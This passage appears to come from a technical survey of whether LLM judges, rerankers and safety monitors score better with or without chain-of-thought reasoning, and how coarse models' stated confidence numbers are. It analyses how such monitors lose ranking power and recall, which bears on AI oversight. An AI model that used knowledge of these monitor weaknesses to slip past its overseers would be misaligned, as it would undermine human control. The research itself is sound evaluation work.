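| GPT-4o | 88.0% → 87.4% | 83.2% → 83.6% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 79.3% → 72.7% | 81.5% → 78.7% |
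| Mistral 7B | 72.1% → 63.8% | 74.0% → 62.6% |
| Prometheus-2 7B | 75.2% → 64.6% | 81.6% → 72.1% |

GPT-4o lost almost nothing, although its distribution narrowed more than Llama's did on RewardBench, so how much the scores narrow is a poor guide to how much the ranking suffers. Direct scoring won 30 of the 40 comparisons that used the mean, including those in which the judge rated both answers in one prompt. It did better even on RewardBench's reasoning questions, where Llama scored 81.9% directly and 70.2% after an explanation.

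Dropping the explanation raised average accuracy on RewardBench by 6.5 points with the mean but by only 1.4 points with the mode, so anyone who used only the written rating would have missed most of the loss in accuracy.

### Sorting search results

Many search systems work in two stages. A fast method such as BM25, which matches keywords, finds perhaps a hundred passages, and a slower model called a reranker reorders them by relevance. A pointwise reranker scores each passage separately, much as a monitor scores a message. Its score is the probability it assigns to "true" (relevant) relative to "false".

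Jedidi, Chuang and colleagues (2025), in *Don't "Overthink" Passage Reranking*, trained Qwen2.5 models of three sizes on about 386,000 query-passage pairs. One version learned to give only the label. Another, which reproduces an earlier reranker described in *Rank1* (2025), learned to write a chain of thought first, using chains from DeepSeek-R1. In a third condition, the researchers made this second version answer immediately by inserting a sentence saying that the thinking was finished.

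They measured ranking with NDCG@10, which gives credit for placing the best passages near the top. If gᵢ is the grade people gave to the passage in position i, a common version is

DCG = Σᵢ gᵢ / log₂(i + 1), summed over the first ten positions

NDCG@10 = 100 × DCG / (DCG of the best possible order)

In NDCG@10, a passage in first place counts for its full grade, one in second place for 63% of its grade, and one in tenth place for 29%. Like AUROC, NDCG@10 depends only on the order of the scores.

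The table shows average NDCG@10 on MS MARCO and BRIGHT. MS MARCO contains ordinary web searches, while BRIGHT contains questions on subjects such as economics, coding and mathematics that can't be matched to a passage without reasoning.

| Model size | Test | Trained to answer directly | Trained to reason | Trained to reason, reasoning off |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5B | MS MARCO | 61.3 | 55.9 | 56.7 |
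| 1.5B | BRIGHT | 19.0 | 15.6 | 11.6 |
| 3B | MS MARCO | 61.5 | 57.8 | 58.3 |
| 3B | BRIGHT | 24.6 | 23.6 | 23.4 |
| 7B | MS MARCO | 62.4 | 57.4 | 58.8 |
| 7B | BRIGHT | 31.0 | 27.8 | 30.8 |

The direct version did best in every row. At 7B, turning reasoning off almost eliminated the gap on BRIGHT, but at 1.5B it made the reasoning model worse. The BRIGHT results for small models have little practical meaning, because every 1.5B and 3B reranker produced a worse order than the first-stage search, which scored 27.0.

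On one MS MARCO test set, the 7B direct model scored 11.4% of passages between 0.1 and 0.9. The reasoning model scored almost none in that range and 29.0% above 0.9. With its reasoning turned off, it scored 21.4% between 0.1 and 0.9. Jedidi and colleagues conclude that reasoning polarizes the scores, so the model can't represent partial relevance.

But more scores in the middle evidently don't guarantee a better ranking. The model with 21.4% of its scores there ranked MS MARCO passages worse than the one with 11.4%, at 58.8 against 62.4. Comparing the same model with and without reasoning is more convincing. Reasoning improved its F1 for yes-or-no relevance on four of the five MS MARCO sets but made its average ranking worse.

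In one case, the query was how to help a jammed finger, and the passage compared jammed fingers with broken ones, offering only that a splint might treat both. The direct model scored the passage 0.374. The reasoning model wrote that it was "somewhat relevant", but then reasoned that the task was to judge relevance, not completeness, and answered "true" with a score of 0.999. That answer is sensible for a yes-or-no question, so the question format is partly at fault. A reranker asked for a degree of relevance might have concluded that the passage was somewhat relevant.

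Reasoning can also push too many scores to the bottom of the scale. *Rank1* describes a query about the origins of COVID-19 for which its model rejected every passage because none named the particular market in Wuhan that the model expected. The model did better when the prompt told it to assume that the user knew nothing about the disease.

### Is polarization the cause?

*Beyond Polarization* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tests whether larger models or better training would remove the gap. The researchers trained seven Qwen models, from 0.6 to 32 billion parameters, to score passages with and without reasoning. The reasoning versions learned from chains written by either DeepSeek-R1 or Gemini 3 Pro. On BRIGHT and two MS MARCO test sets, the models ranked passages better without reasoning in 41 of 42 comparisons. The exception was on BRIGHT, where a 14B model did half a point better with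 reasoning. Llama 3.1 8B also ranked passages better without reasoning on all three sets.

The gap shrinks as models get larger in Chen and colleagues' figures for the Qwen3 family, although they call it stable across sizes. With DeepSeek chains, the gap on BRIGHT was 7.3 points at 0.6B, 3.7 at 8B and 1.6 at both 14B and 32B. On one MS MARCO set it fell from 12.1 to 2.6. The Qwen2.5 models, which started at 7B, showed no clear trend. Larger models still lose something, but they seem to lose less than smaller ones, at least up to about 14B.

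Training models on more persuasive reasoning didn't improve their rankings. In a sample of 200 items, human readers preferred Gemini's chains of thought to DeepSeek's 70% of the time, but models trained on Gemini's chains ranked passages worse in 14 of 21 comparisons.

Earlier researchers had offered three explanations for the gap: more wrong yes-or-no verdicts, polarized scores and poor calibration. On polarization, Chen and colleagues cite Jedidi's team and *TFRank* (Fan, Chen and colleagues, 2025). The TFRank team trained small rerankers to work with or without a chain of thought, using graded relevance scores from 0 to 4 as well as yes-or-no labels. On BRIGHT, the 0.6B version scored 18.3 without reasoning and 9.5 with it, and its relevance scores were more concentrated after reasoning. The keyword search alone scored 13.7, so the size of the drop is probably due as much to the tiny model's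 poor reasoning as to polarization.

The reasoning data was still useful for training. When Fan and colleagues left the chains out of training, the model's direct score fell from 18.3 to 16.3. Chegini and colleagues' safety detector also got better at direct scoring after training on chains. But Jedidi and colleagues' models did worse with reasoning turned off than models that had never been trained to reason, perhaps because they had been trained to give a label only after a real chain, whereas Fan and colleagues' model had also been trained to give one directly.

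The calibration finding comes from *Rethinking Reasoning in Document Ranking* (Lu, Huang and colleagues, 2026), which Chen and colleagues cite as *The Overthinking Predicament*. Among the rerankers Lu and colleagues trained, direct scoring beat reasoning on BRIGHT by 9.0 points at 4B and 6.1 at 8B. They also measured expected calibration error, which groups passages by score and averages the gap between each group's mean score and the share of its passages that are relevant. The error was 0.105 for the 8B direct model and 0.151 for the 8B reasoning model.

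Worse calibration alone can't explain the worse ranking, because scores can be miscalibrated and still put passages in the same order. Lu and colleagues also found that the reasoning model output "true" more often. On web searches, the 8B reasoning model accepted 35.9% of relevant passages and 14.5% of irrelevant ones, while the direct scorer accepted 25.5% and 5.8%. Lowering the threshold on the direct scores would also have raised both rates, so these figures don't show which model separates the passages better.

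When two passages had the same probability, Lu and colleagues ordered them by the difference between the model's raw scores for "true" and "false". Rounding near 1 therefore can't fully explain why models ranked passages worse with reasoning in their tests. At least some of the order was wrong or missing in the raw scores too.

### Three attempted repairs

Chen and colleagues tried a fix for each explanation. To reduce wrong verdicts, they used reinforcement learning to reward the reasoning model mainly for correct labels. To reduce polarization, they trained models to give a relevance grade from 0 to 4 alongside the label, and averaged the two scores. To address calibration, they had one model write the chain of thought and a second model give the score after reading the query, the passage and that chain.

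The table below shows the average gaps between direct scoring and reasoning, calculated from their published results for the 0.6B, 8B and 14B models. The first two rows cover all three test sets, and the third covers only the two MS MARCO sets.

| Repair | Average gap before | Average gap after |
|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning for correct labels | 6.2 | 2.0 |
| Separate model for scoring | 6.2 | 3.3 |
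| Relevance grades for both methods | 8.4 | 4.9 |

Chen and colleagues emphasize that direct scoring stayed ahead, but each repair removed a large part of the gap, with reinforcement learning removing about two thirds. The remaining differences are sometimes too small to trust individually. For the 14B model on one MS MARCO set, the gap after reinforcement learning was 0.3 points, while direct scores on that set had a standard deviation of 1.7 across three training runs.

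Even after reinforcement learning, direct scoring still ranked better than reasoning in all nine combinations of model size and test set, although the reasoning models had matched or beaten its yes-or-no accuracy in eight of them. This is good evidence that correct verdicts aren't enough for a good ranking. The relevance grades also improved direct scoring, so the best reranker used the grades without reasoning.

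To test whether the reasoning itself hurt ranking, Chen and colleagues trained an 8B model to write its label, then its reasoning, then the same label again. Ranking by the probability of the first label gave an NDCG@10 of 72.7 on one MS MARCO set, and ranking by the second gave 68.2. On BRIGHT, the scores were 22.0 and 19.5. They conclude that writing out the reasoning weakened the ranking signal.

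However, the test doesn't isolate the effect of reasoning, because the first label was already in the text when the model wrote the second, and the model could copy it. Welch and colleagues' experiments with masked answers suggest that copying alone could degrade the score. A control with irrelevant text between the two labels, or no text at all, would show how much the reasoning contributed. Whatever the cause, a monitor that must explain its score could give the score first and the reasons afterwards.

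Chen and colleagues propose a deeper explanation, which they describe as heuristic. Let R be how relevant a passage is, h the model's internal state after reading it, and t the chain of thought it writes. If the score depended on t alone, a result from information theory, the data-processing inequality, would apply:

I(R; t) ≤ I(R; h)

Here, I is a measure of how much one quantity reveals about another. Text can't carry more information about relevance than the state that produced it, and may carry less. A yes-or-no verdict only requires knowing which side of a threshold a passage falls on, so it can still be correct after a loss of information that would make a fine-grained ranking inaccurate.

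But the model can still use the query and the passage when it gives its final score, so the score doesn't depend on t alone, and the inequality allows a loss without guaranteeing one. In Welch and colleagues' masking experiments, hiding only the written answer restored most of the lost ranking performance on short factual questions. This suggests that the written conclusion may cause more of the loss than the use of text in general.

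Listwise rerankers offer some support for this. They read many passages together and write out an order, so they have no separate probability for each passage that could become extreme. In Lu and colleagues' tests, reasoning lowered their performance by only 0.3 to 1.9 points, compared with about 4 to 9 for pointwise models. The training data differed, so the comparison is rough. Reasoning helped listwise models on examples from their training data but not on new ones, which suggests that overfitting is a cause of the smaller loss.

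Long chains weren't necessary either. Reinforcement learning cut the 8B listwise model's average chain from 398 to 172 tokens while its rankings improved. *Stop Overthinking* (2026) gives an example in which another listwise reranker repeatedly reconsidered settled decisions, then returned to its original order. The paper trains that reranker on shorter chains that the model generated itself.

### When judges need to explain

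Judges can also pick the better of two answers instead of scoring each one. On this task, the small models in Wang, Zhang and Choi's study did need reasoning. On MT-Bench, Prometheus-2 picked the better answer 75.4% of the time when it wrote an explanation first and 33.4% when it didn't, which is much worse than guessing. Skipping the explanation lowered Mistral 7B's accuracy from 73.5% to 65.5%. It also lowered GPT-4o's accuracy slightly on MT-Bench, but raised it from 88.6% to 90.5% on RewardBench.

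Comparing two texts in one step is probably too hard for a small model. But Prometheus-2 reached 81.6% when it rated each answer separately and without reasoning, so changing the task worked better than adding an explanation.

*Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (Feng, Wang and colleagues, 2025) provides the main evidence that judges become less reliable when they stop explaining. Its test, SAGE, has 650 questions with six answers each. A judge compares every pair of answers twice, with the order swapped, and the test measures how often the two verdicts conflict. In the easy version, six models of varying ability wrote the answers. In the hard version, one capable model wrote all six, so the answers differ only subtly.

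When Feng and colleagues told the 13 judges to give only a verdict, ten became less consistent on easy pairs and three became more consistent. On hard pairs, seven got worse and six got better. The table gives the share of hard pairs with conflicting verdicts for some of the judges.

| Judge | After an explanation | Verdict only |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-30B | 41.3% | 64.9% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite | 41.5% | 55.0% |
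| Llama 3.1 8B | 57.3% | 62.5% |
| Qwen3-4B | 38.8% | 38.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 25.0% | 24.4% |
| GPT-4o mini | 50.2% | 41.7% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 46.7% | 34.9% |

The results only partly fit Feng and colleagues' conclusion that weaker judges need explanations while the best can do without them. Without explanations, Qwen3-4B was unaffected, the much larger Qwen3-30B became far less consistent, and GPT-4o mini improved. Gemini 2.5 Pro reasons before it answers by design, so asking it for a bare verdict may have removed only the visible explanation. In a separate test, OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b became more consistent when it reasoned for longer.

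A judge can be consistent without producing a fine ranking. If it called every pair a tie, it would never contradict itself and would score perfectly on this measure. Across the 13 judges, inconsistency rates had a rank correlation of 0.89 with error rates, but that doesn't show the measure works for comparing two prompts given to the same judge. Feng and colleagues also used only the written verdicts, which, like the mode, leave out the probabilities that made direct scoring better in the rating experiments.

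SAGE includes one result on separate ratings, a check of whether the answer with the higher rating also won the side-by-side comparison. Dropping explanations improved this agreement for only four of the 13 judges on easy questions, but for nine on hard questions, including DeepSeek-V3, which rose from 20.2% to 29.8%. Explanations seem to help more with obvious differences than with subtle ones, though Llama 3.1 8B and three others got worse without them on the hard questions too.

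### Tasks and model sizes

Reasoning most clearly harms models trained to score one item at a time. The harm appears at every size from 0.6B to 32B and is usually largest in the smallest models. Even on BRIGHT, whose questions call for reasoning, it helped only in certain subjects. Jedidi and colleagues' smaller models ranked psychology and programming passages better with reasoning, but at 7B it helped only in competition mathematics, where scores were below 6 both with and without it.

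Reasoning did better in a few cases where models had little or no task-specific training. With no such training, Chen and colleagues' Qwen2.5-7B scored 15.3 on BRIGHT with reasoning and 11.1 without, and Qwen3-8B gained 4.4 points from reasoning on one MS MARCO set. But the larger Qwen3-32B, also without task-specific training, scored 58.5 with reasoning and 67.7 directly on the other MS MARCO set. An 8B model trained on only 10,000 examples ranked BRIGHT passages better with reasoning, but direct scoring became better as the training data grew.

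These results give operators some grounds for having a small, untrained monitor reason before it scores, and stronger grounds if the monitor must compare two items. For a trained monitor that scores single messages, they favour direct scoring, as do the recall figures for safety detectors. There is least evidence for the largest models. GPT-4o was the only leading commercial model in the rating experiments that used probabilities, and it made almost no difference whether GPT-4o scored directly or gave a brief explanation.

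## How few numbers models use when they state their confidence

Stated confidence is the easiest score to get when a model's provider doesn't reveal token probabilities. But models use very few of the 101 numbers on the usual scale from 0 to 100, even when they answer without reasoning. The full scale would be fine enough for most review queues.

Dai and Wang (2026), in *Beyond 0–100*, had six models answer questions and rate their confidence in each answer from 0 (no confidence) to 100 (absolute certainty). The questions came from MMLU, GSM8K (school mathematics problems) and TruthfulQA (questions that invite common misconceptions). The table gives averages over the three datasets.

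| Model | Commonest number | Share of answers with it | Accuracy on those answers | Share of top three numbers | Different numbers used |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 95 | 42.1% | 85% | 85.3% | 21 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 100 | 68.4% | 79% | 92.1% | 17 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 90 | 35.6% | 79% | 78.2% | 28 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 90 | 38.9% | 76% | 81.5% | 24 |
| Qwen3-235B | 95 | 51.2% | 83% | 88.6% | 19 |
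| Qwen3-30B | 100 | 55.8% | 71% | 90.3% | 15 |

If Gemini flagged messages the way it answered these questions, about two thirds of its flags would have the top score, and no threshold could separate those flags from one another.

Chain of thought can't be the main reason models use so few numbers. On MMLU and TruthfulQA, the prompt allowed only an answer and a number, and the two Llama 4 models, which have no built-in reasoning mode, still used just 23 to 30 different numbers. On GSM8K, the prompt asked for a step-by-step solution first, and all six models used fewer numbers than on the other two datasets. But GSM8K is also a different kind of task, so this doesn't show that reasoning caused the drop.

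Dai and Wang also summarize each model's spread of numbers by its entropy. If a model gives the i-th number in a share pᵢ of its answers, the entropy is

H = −Σᵢ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ

A model that used all 101 numbers equally often would have an entropy of 6.66 bits. The reported values range from 0.95 bits for Gemini to 1.88 for Llama 4 Maverick. An entropy of H bits is equivalent to using 2^H numbers equally often, so these models were in effect choosing among two to four numbers. Gemini's real entropy must be higher than reported, since the shares in the table imply at least 1.37 bits, but it would still be a small fraction of 6.66.

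Dai and Wang also report a figure that is harder to explain, an AUROC of 0.79 for how well Gemini's confidence separated its right answers from its wrong ones. Gemini was right on 79% of the answers it rated 100 and on 78% of all answers, so it rated wrong answers 100 at almost the same rate as right ones. Even if it had ranked all the other answers perfectly, its AUROC couldn't have been much above 0.6. Other studies confirm that models use few numbers, but the results on how well those numbers rank answers, including the comparison of scales, are less trustworthy until someone repeats them.

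### A scale from 0 to 20

Dai and Wang compared scales with meta-d′, a measure from the psychology of perception. It divides confidences into high and low at a cut-off. If H is the share of right answers with high confidence and F is the share of wrong answers with high confidence, then

meta-d′ = Φ⁻¹(H) − Φ⁻¹(F)

where Φ⁻¹ converts a share into a distance on the bell curve, in standard deviations. If 80% of right answers and 40% of wrong ones have high confidence, meta-d′ is about 1.09. If confidence is unrelated to correctness, it is zero. Dividing by d′, a related measure of performance on the task itself, gives a ratio meant to be comparable between easy and hard tasks.

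Across the six models and Llama 3 8B, this ratio averaged 0.70 on a scale from 0 to 5, 0.77 on 0 to 10, 0.82 on 0 to 20, 0.77 on 0 to 50 and 0.76 on 0 to 100. Every model did better on 0 to 20 than on 0 to 100, though GPT-5.2 improved only from 0.92 to 0.95. Models also rounded less on the shorter scale. On MMLU, GPT-5.2 chose a multiple of five for 94% of answers on 0 to 100 and 61% on 0 to 20.

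The choice of cut-off may explain part of this result. Dai and Wang rescaled all confidences to a 0 to 1 scale and counted those above 0.9 as high, with 0.95 as an alternative. On a scale from 0 to 10, only a 10 is above 0.9, while on 0 to 20 both 19 and 20 are. The same problem affects their test of a scale from 60 to 100, where the ratio fell for all six models. If a model kept writing 95, its rescaled confidence would be 0.875, below the cut-off, even though its confidences ranked the answers just as before. AUROC needs no cut-off, so it would be better for comparing scales.

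### The pull of round numbers

Models favor multiples of five even when a confidence scale has an awkward range, which suggests they don't use the scale like a ruler. On a scale from 0 to 73, between 71% and 83% of the confidences were multiples of five, depending on the model. On a scale from 3 to 38, only 7 of the 36 whole numbers are multiples of five, but the models chose them 58% to 68% of the time. They also went out of range more often on this scale, with 9% to 21% of their numbers falling well outside it.

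Dai and Wang conclude that models use few numbers because some number tokens appear more often than others in their training text. As evidence, they measured the probabilities that two open models assigned to number tokens on MMLU. Multiples of five received 92% and 94% of the probability on the 0 to 100 scale, and 67% and 70% on the 0 to 20 scale. These probabilities closely matched how often the models wrote round numbers.

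That match is almost automatic, because a model usually writes the token to which it assigns the highest probability. It shows that the preference exists before the model writes a number, but not where the preference comes from. Models may favour 95 because the token is common, or because people also tend to use round numbers when they state their confidence.

The same pattern appears in translation, on a different scale. In *Speaking in Self-Assessing Tongues*, Marashian, Palmer and von der Wense (2026) had two open models rate their confidence in each word of a translation from 0 to 1. Every rating was a multiple of 0.1, which allows at most eleven levels, although the models could have given finer numbers such as 0.83 or 0.917. For one model, Aya23, 97% of the ratings were multiples of 0.2. When the models chose from six phrases instead, from "very uncertain" to "very certain", the phrases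 were slightly better than numbers at detecting errors for one model and slightly worse for the other.

### When no threshold lies in between

In *Evaluation Pitfalls and Sparsity Limitations in LLM-based Confidence Estimates for Classification*, Merdjanovska, Zaidan and Rücklé (2026) had Qwen3-32B label 872 film-review sentences from the SST-2 dataset as positive or negative and state its confidence in each label. The model used only eight different numbers, and more than half of its confidences were exactly 95%, so someone setting a threshold would have few cutoffs to choose from.

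Suppose an operator wants the accepted labels to be at least 98% accurate and sends the rest to a person. Rejecting the least confident 23.6% leaves an accuracy of 97.9%. The next possible threshold rejects 39.7% and gives 98.7%. The roughly 140 sentences between these thresholds have the same score, so the operator must send them all to a person to gain the last tenth of a percentage point.

Accuracy-rejection curves are often drawn with linear interpolation, which hides this jump. Such a curve plots the accuracy of the accepted answers against the share rejected, and the area under it serves as a summary. With only eight scores, the curve has few real points. Linear interpolation joins them with straight lines, as if the operator could choose any point in between. Stepwise interpolation keeps the accuracy flat until the next real threshold.

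Linear interpolation can greatly inflate the area for a score that contains no information. Suppose a model is right 70% of the time and always states the same confidence. The operator can either accept everything, with 70% accuracy, or reject everything, which by convention counts as 100% accuracy. A straight line between these two points gives an area of 0.85, while the stepwise area is 0.70.

The next table gives the areas for Qwen3-32B, averaged over four classification datasets.

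| Score | Linear area | Stepwise area | Share of the five commonest scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement among four samples | 0.808 | 0.683 | 100% |
| Stated confidence | 0.758 | 0.713 | 92% |
| Stated confidence, with a second guess | 0.757 | 0.731 | 93% |
| Average of four stated confidences | 0.741 | 0.734 | 45% |
| Token probability of the label | 0.723 | 0.723 | 0% |

The agreement score ranks first when the points of the accuracy-rejection curve are joined with straight lines, and last when they are joined with steps. It also fell from first to last when steps replaced straight lines for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, for which token probabilities were unavailable. Merdjanovska and colleagues trace the error to scikit-learn, a widely used programming library whose general function for computing the area under a curve joins points with straight lines. The library has functions that avoid this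 for some other curves, but not for accuracy-rejection curves.

### Weighting the digits

A model that writes 95 also assigned probabilities to the digits it didn't write. Merdjanovska and colleagues use these to turn the stated number into a finer score. If P(first = d) is the probability that the first digit is d, and P(second = d) is the same for the second digit, then

score = Σ_d 10d × P(first = d) + Σ_d d × P(second = d)

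with both sums running from 0 to 9. In this invented example, the model writes 95 for both answers:

| | First digit | Second digit | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer A | 9 (0.90), 8 (0.10) | 5 (0.80), 0 (0.20) | 89 + 4 = 93.0 |
| Answer B | 9 (0.60), 8 (0.30), 7 (0.10) | 5 (0.70), 8 (0.10), 0 (0.20) | 85 + 4.3 = 89.3 |

The stated numbers tie, but the weighted scores put A above B.

The formula is an approximation, because the second digit depends on the first. Suppose a model would write 95 with probability 0.6 and 80 with probability 0.4, for an average of 89. Once it has written the 9, the second digit is certain to be 5, so the formula gives 54 + 32 + 5 = 91. Merdjanovska and colleagues acknowledge this but argue that the first digit matters most.

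Taken literally, the formula has a bigger problem with 100, because it counts the leading 1 as 10. If a model has a 0.8 probability of writing 95 and a 0.2 probability of writing 100, its average is 96, but the formula gives 72 + 2 + 5 = 79. Putting more probability on 100 would then lower the score. Qwen3-32B never wrote 100 on SST-2, but the formula would need a correction for a model like Gemini 3.1 Pro.

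Digit weighting raised the number of different scores on SST-2 from 8 to 630. The operator had to reject 28.1% of the sentences to reach 98% accuracy, down from 39.7%. Across the four datasets, the stepwise area rose from 0.713 to 0.736. Averaging four stated confidences gives about the same result but takes four times as much compute.

The SST-2 result is weaker than it looks. The reported accuracies imply that about 7 of the 140 tied sentences had wrong labels. An operator who rejected tied sentences at random could expect to reach 98% accuracy after about 22 of them, having rejected about 26% of all sentences. That is slightly better than digit weighting did. AUROC, which doesn't increase just because a score has more thresholds, rose only from 0.661 to 0.670 on average. The digit probabilities seem to add only a little information about which answers are right. They might still help more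 at a strict false positive limit, where Song and Lee gained a lot by breaking ties with token probabilities, but Merdjanovska and colleagues didn't test this.

Digit weighting also had a higher AUROC than the probability of the label itself, which scored 0.623. But that gap is small enough for the prompt to matter. In *Same Answer, Different Confidence*, Kim and Kang (2026) kept each answer fixed and changed only the prompt in which they measured its token probability. When the prompt asked for a confidence as well as a short answer, the token probability's AUROC was about 0.04 higher on average. Merdjanovska and colleagues took their label probabilities from a prompt that didn't ask for a confidence.

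How a model splits numbers into tokens also affects the method. *Expected Value Alignment for Generative Reward Modeling in Formal Mathematics Verification* (2026) points out that 3.85 may become four tokens in one model and three in another, so the probability of the first digit is a noisy guide to the whole number. It avoids this problem by using ratings that each fit in one token, such as 1 to 5, and takes their mean, as in the grading experiments. *ConfTuner* (2025) also avoids the problem by computing a probability for every number on a scale from 0 to 9 or 0 to 100 in a single step.

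### Where the stated number comes from

A model could work out its confidence when asked for it, or look up a judgement it formed earlier. *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence?* (Kumaran, Conmy and colleagues, 2026) tested which of these happens, mainly on Gemma 3 27B with trivia questions. In the prompt, a line break came after the answer, then the request for the model's confidence.

In one experiment, researchers copied the model's internal activations at the line break from a question it answered with low confidence into one it answered with high confidence. The stated confidence fell, although the text of the second question and its answer hadn't changed. Copying activations between two questions with similar confidence didn't produce this shift.

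In another experiment, Kumaran and colleagues blocked attention to earlier parts of the text from the position where the model writes its confidence. Blocking attention to the question and answer changed about 10% of the stated numbers, no more than a control did. Blocking attention to the line break changed about 21%. They conclude that the model judges its answer immediately after writing it, stores the result and retrieves it on request. Because the interventions had only partial effects, they describe this as the main way the model produces its stated confidence, but not the only one.

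The stored judgement contains more than the answer's token probabilities. Six summaries of those probabilities together explained 10% of the variation in stated confidence, and the activations at the line break explained another 38%. In the translation study, too, stated confidence and token probability were almost unrelated, with average rank correlations of 0.16 at most.

If a model's stored judgement is finer than the number it states, the model must lose detail when it puts the judgement into words. *Wired for Overconfidence* (2026) partly supports this. It traced inflated confidence to a small set of components in the middle and late layers, which respond little to whether the answer is correct and may push the output towards a high default. Adjusting the ten most important components greatly improved calibration.

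The judgement behind the stated confidence may also be coarse. In *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness* (Kumaran, 2026), models stated their confidence in an answer and later decided whether to keep or withdraw it. Stated confidence predicted that decision better than it predicted whether the answer was right, by 0.16 in AUROC on average. In Gemma 4 31B, the activations just after the answer already formed two clusters that closely matched the answers the model later kept and those it withdrew. Kumaran looked for clusters along a direction chosen to separate these two groups, so we should expect some gap between them. But if the judgement is close to a yes or no, changing the confidence scale can't make it much finer.

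### Number format or reasoning

Gemma 4 31B is the clearest case of the number format making confidence scores coarse. With reasoning off, it gave a confidence of 100 to more than 98% of its answers on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, although none of the four models in that part of Kumaran's study got half of the questions right. When Gemma had to choose among ten phrases instead of giving a number, its confidence varied and predicted which answers it would later withdraw.

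*Different Facets of Verbalised Overconfidence* (2026) also found numbers to be the worst format. When a model should have been uncertain, it expressed certainty 14% of the time if it used words, 27% if it could decline to answer, and 80% if it had to give a number. Phrases don't always help, though. Magistral Small, a reasoning model that Kumaran and colleagues tested, rated about 92% of its answers "almost certain".

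Reasoning had little effect on how many numbers models used. When Merdjanovska and colleagues repeated their tests with reasoning on, the five most common numbers made up 89% of Qwen3-32B's stated confidences, compared with 92% without reasoning, and 90% of Claude 3.7 Sonnet's, compared with 96%. Switching to a 0 to 9 scale, without reasoning, didn't help either. Qwen3-32B used seven of the ten numbers on SST-2, mostly 8 and 9, and the stepwise area over all four datasets barely changed.

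The two causes can combine, as they did in the safety detectors that Chegini and colleagues studied. With direct scoring, QwQ-32B caught far fewer unsafe items at 1% false positives using its stated confidence than using its token probabilities. Reasoning can't explain that loss, because the model hadn't reasoned before scoring. After reasoning, the two scores performed nearly equally, mainly because the token probabilities had become much worse at ranking. Someone who compared the scores only after reasoning could easily conclude that the number format does no harm.

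An operator who can see the digit probabilities could tell which of the two causes applies to a given monitor. If the probabilities are still spread over several numbers after the chain of thought, the format is hiding differences that digit weighting can partly recover. If nearly all the probability is on 95, digit weighting can recover little. The grading experiments suggest that the second case may be common, since a brief explanation narrowed GPT-4o's distribution over ratings by more than half. Merdjanovska and colleagues report results for digit weighting only without reasoning, so its value for a monitor that reasons first is unknown.

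## What reasoning does to stated confidence

Reasoning usually makes token probabilities more extreme and worse at ranking. But in the largest comparison of stated confidence, models that reasoned at length used a wider range of confidence levels, and their confidence was a better guide to whether they were right.

### Reasoning models and their ordinary counterparts

*Reasoning Models Better Express Their Confidence* (Yoon, Kim and colleagues, 2025) compared six models trained to reason at length with ordinary chat models from the same four families. Each model answered 1,000 questions from each of six sets. Two sets, TriviaQA and NonambigQA, ask for facts, and the other four contain hard multiple-choice questions from SuperGPQA and MMLU-Pro. The model then placed its confidence in each answer into one of ten bins, from "almost no chance" (0 to 0.1) to "almost certain" (0.9 to 1).

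The researchers report that the reasoning models did better in 33 of 36 combinations of model and dataset. They used the Brier score, expected calibration error and AUROC, which here measures how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones.

The count needs correcting because every figure in the main tables for Qwen3 with thinking switched on is identical to the figure for QwQ, a different model. This is probably a copying error. Without Qwen3, 30 combinations remain. The Brier score improved in all 30, calibration error in 28 and AUROC in 27. On average, calibration error fell from 0.24 to 0.14, while AUROC rose only from 0.67 to 0.71.

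The ordinary models also reasoned step by step before they stated their confidence, so the study mainly compares long chains of thought, in which a model reconsiders its answer, with short ones that go straight to a conclusion. It does not compare scoring after reasoning with scoring without it.

On TriviaQA, the ordinary Qwen2.5 model put more than 80% of its answers in two confidence bins, centred on 85% and 95%. The version trained on DeepSeek-R1's output used more of the scale, and its confidence scores above 60% closely matched its accuracy. Its scores still rarely fell below 55%.

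Higher accuracy explains some of the improvement in calibration. The reasoning version of EXAONE got 57% of SuperGPQA's mathematics questions right, compared with 34% for the ordinary version. An overconfident model that improves that much becomes better calibrated even if its stated confidence stays the same. On the factual questions, though, accuracy changed little or fell. The reasoning version of GLM-4 was seven points less accurate on NonambigQA than the ordinary version, but its calibration error was lower (0.209 against 0.246) and its AUROC was higher (0.721 against 0.643).

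*Evaluating LLM Uncertainty in Long-Form Generation Using Deterministic Ground Truth* (2026) compared pairs of ordinary and reasoning models that wrote long answers. Reasoning reduced calibration error by 60.8%, and the models' higher precision statistically accounted for the improvement. But reasoning also lowered AUROC by 23.3%, and the drop was larger in models trained to reason than in ordinary models that were only prompted to.

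### Ranking the answers

In three of the 30 combinations they tested, all with multiple-choice questions, Yoon and colleagues found that the ordinary model had the higher AUROC. Ordinary models tended to state 95% confidence when the answer they had worked out was among the options, and 85% when it wasn't and they had to choose the closest one. Yoon and colleagues call this advantage unearned because the cue comes from the test's format.

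For ranking, however, the cue is real evidence that an answer is wrong, and two levels are enough to use it. The researchers also suggest that using more levels puts a model at a disadvantage in AUROC, but that is true only if the extra distinctions are wrong. A better objection is that a monitor wouldn't have this cue, since it has no list of options that could reveal an error in its reasoning.

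Some of the gains in ranking also depend on how the model's output is sampled. When the DeepSeek-trained model sampled at random, as its developers recommend, its AUROC was 0.767 on TriviaQA and 0.716 on NonambigQA, slightly below the ordinary model's 0.769 and 0.720. Its calibration error was still much lower than the ordinary model's.

The results look quite different when the models write a plain number instead of choosing a bin. The table gives NonambigQA results for three pairs of models, with the ordinary model before the arrow and the reasoning model after it.

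| Model family | Calibration error, ten bins | AUROC, ten bins | Calibration error, plain number | AUROC, plain number |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 (DeepSeek-trained) | 0.297 → 0.195 | 0.720 → 0.749 | 0.374 → 0.380 | 0.672 → 0.770 |
| GLM-4 | 0.246 → 0.209 | 0.643 → 0.721 | 0.217 → 0.306 | 0.702 → 0.784 |
| EXAONE | 0.302 → 0.288 | 0.721 → 0.743 | 0.357 → 0.330 | 0.647 → 0.796 |

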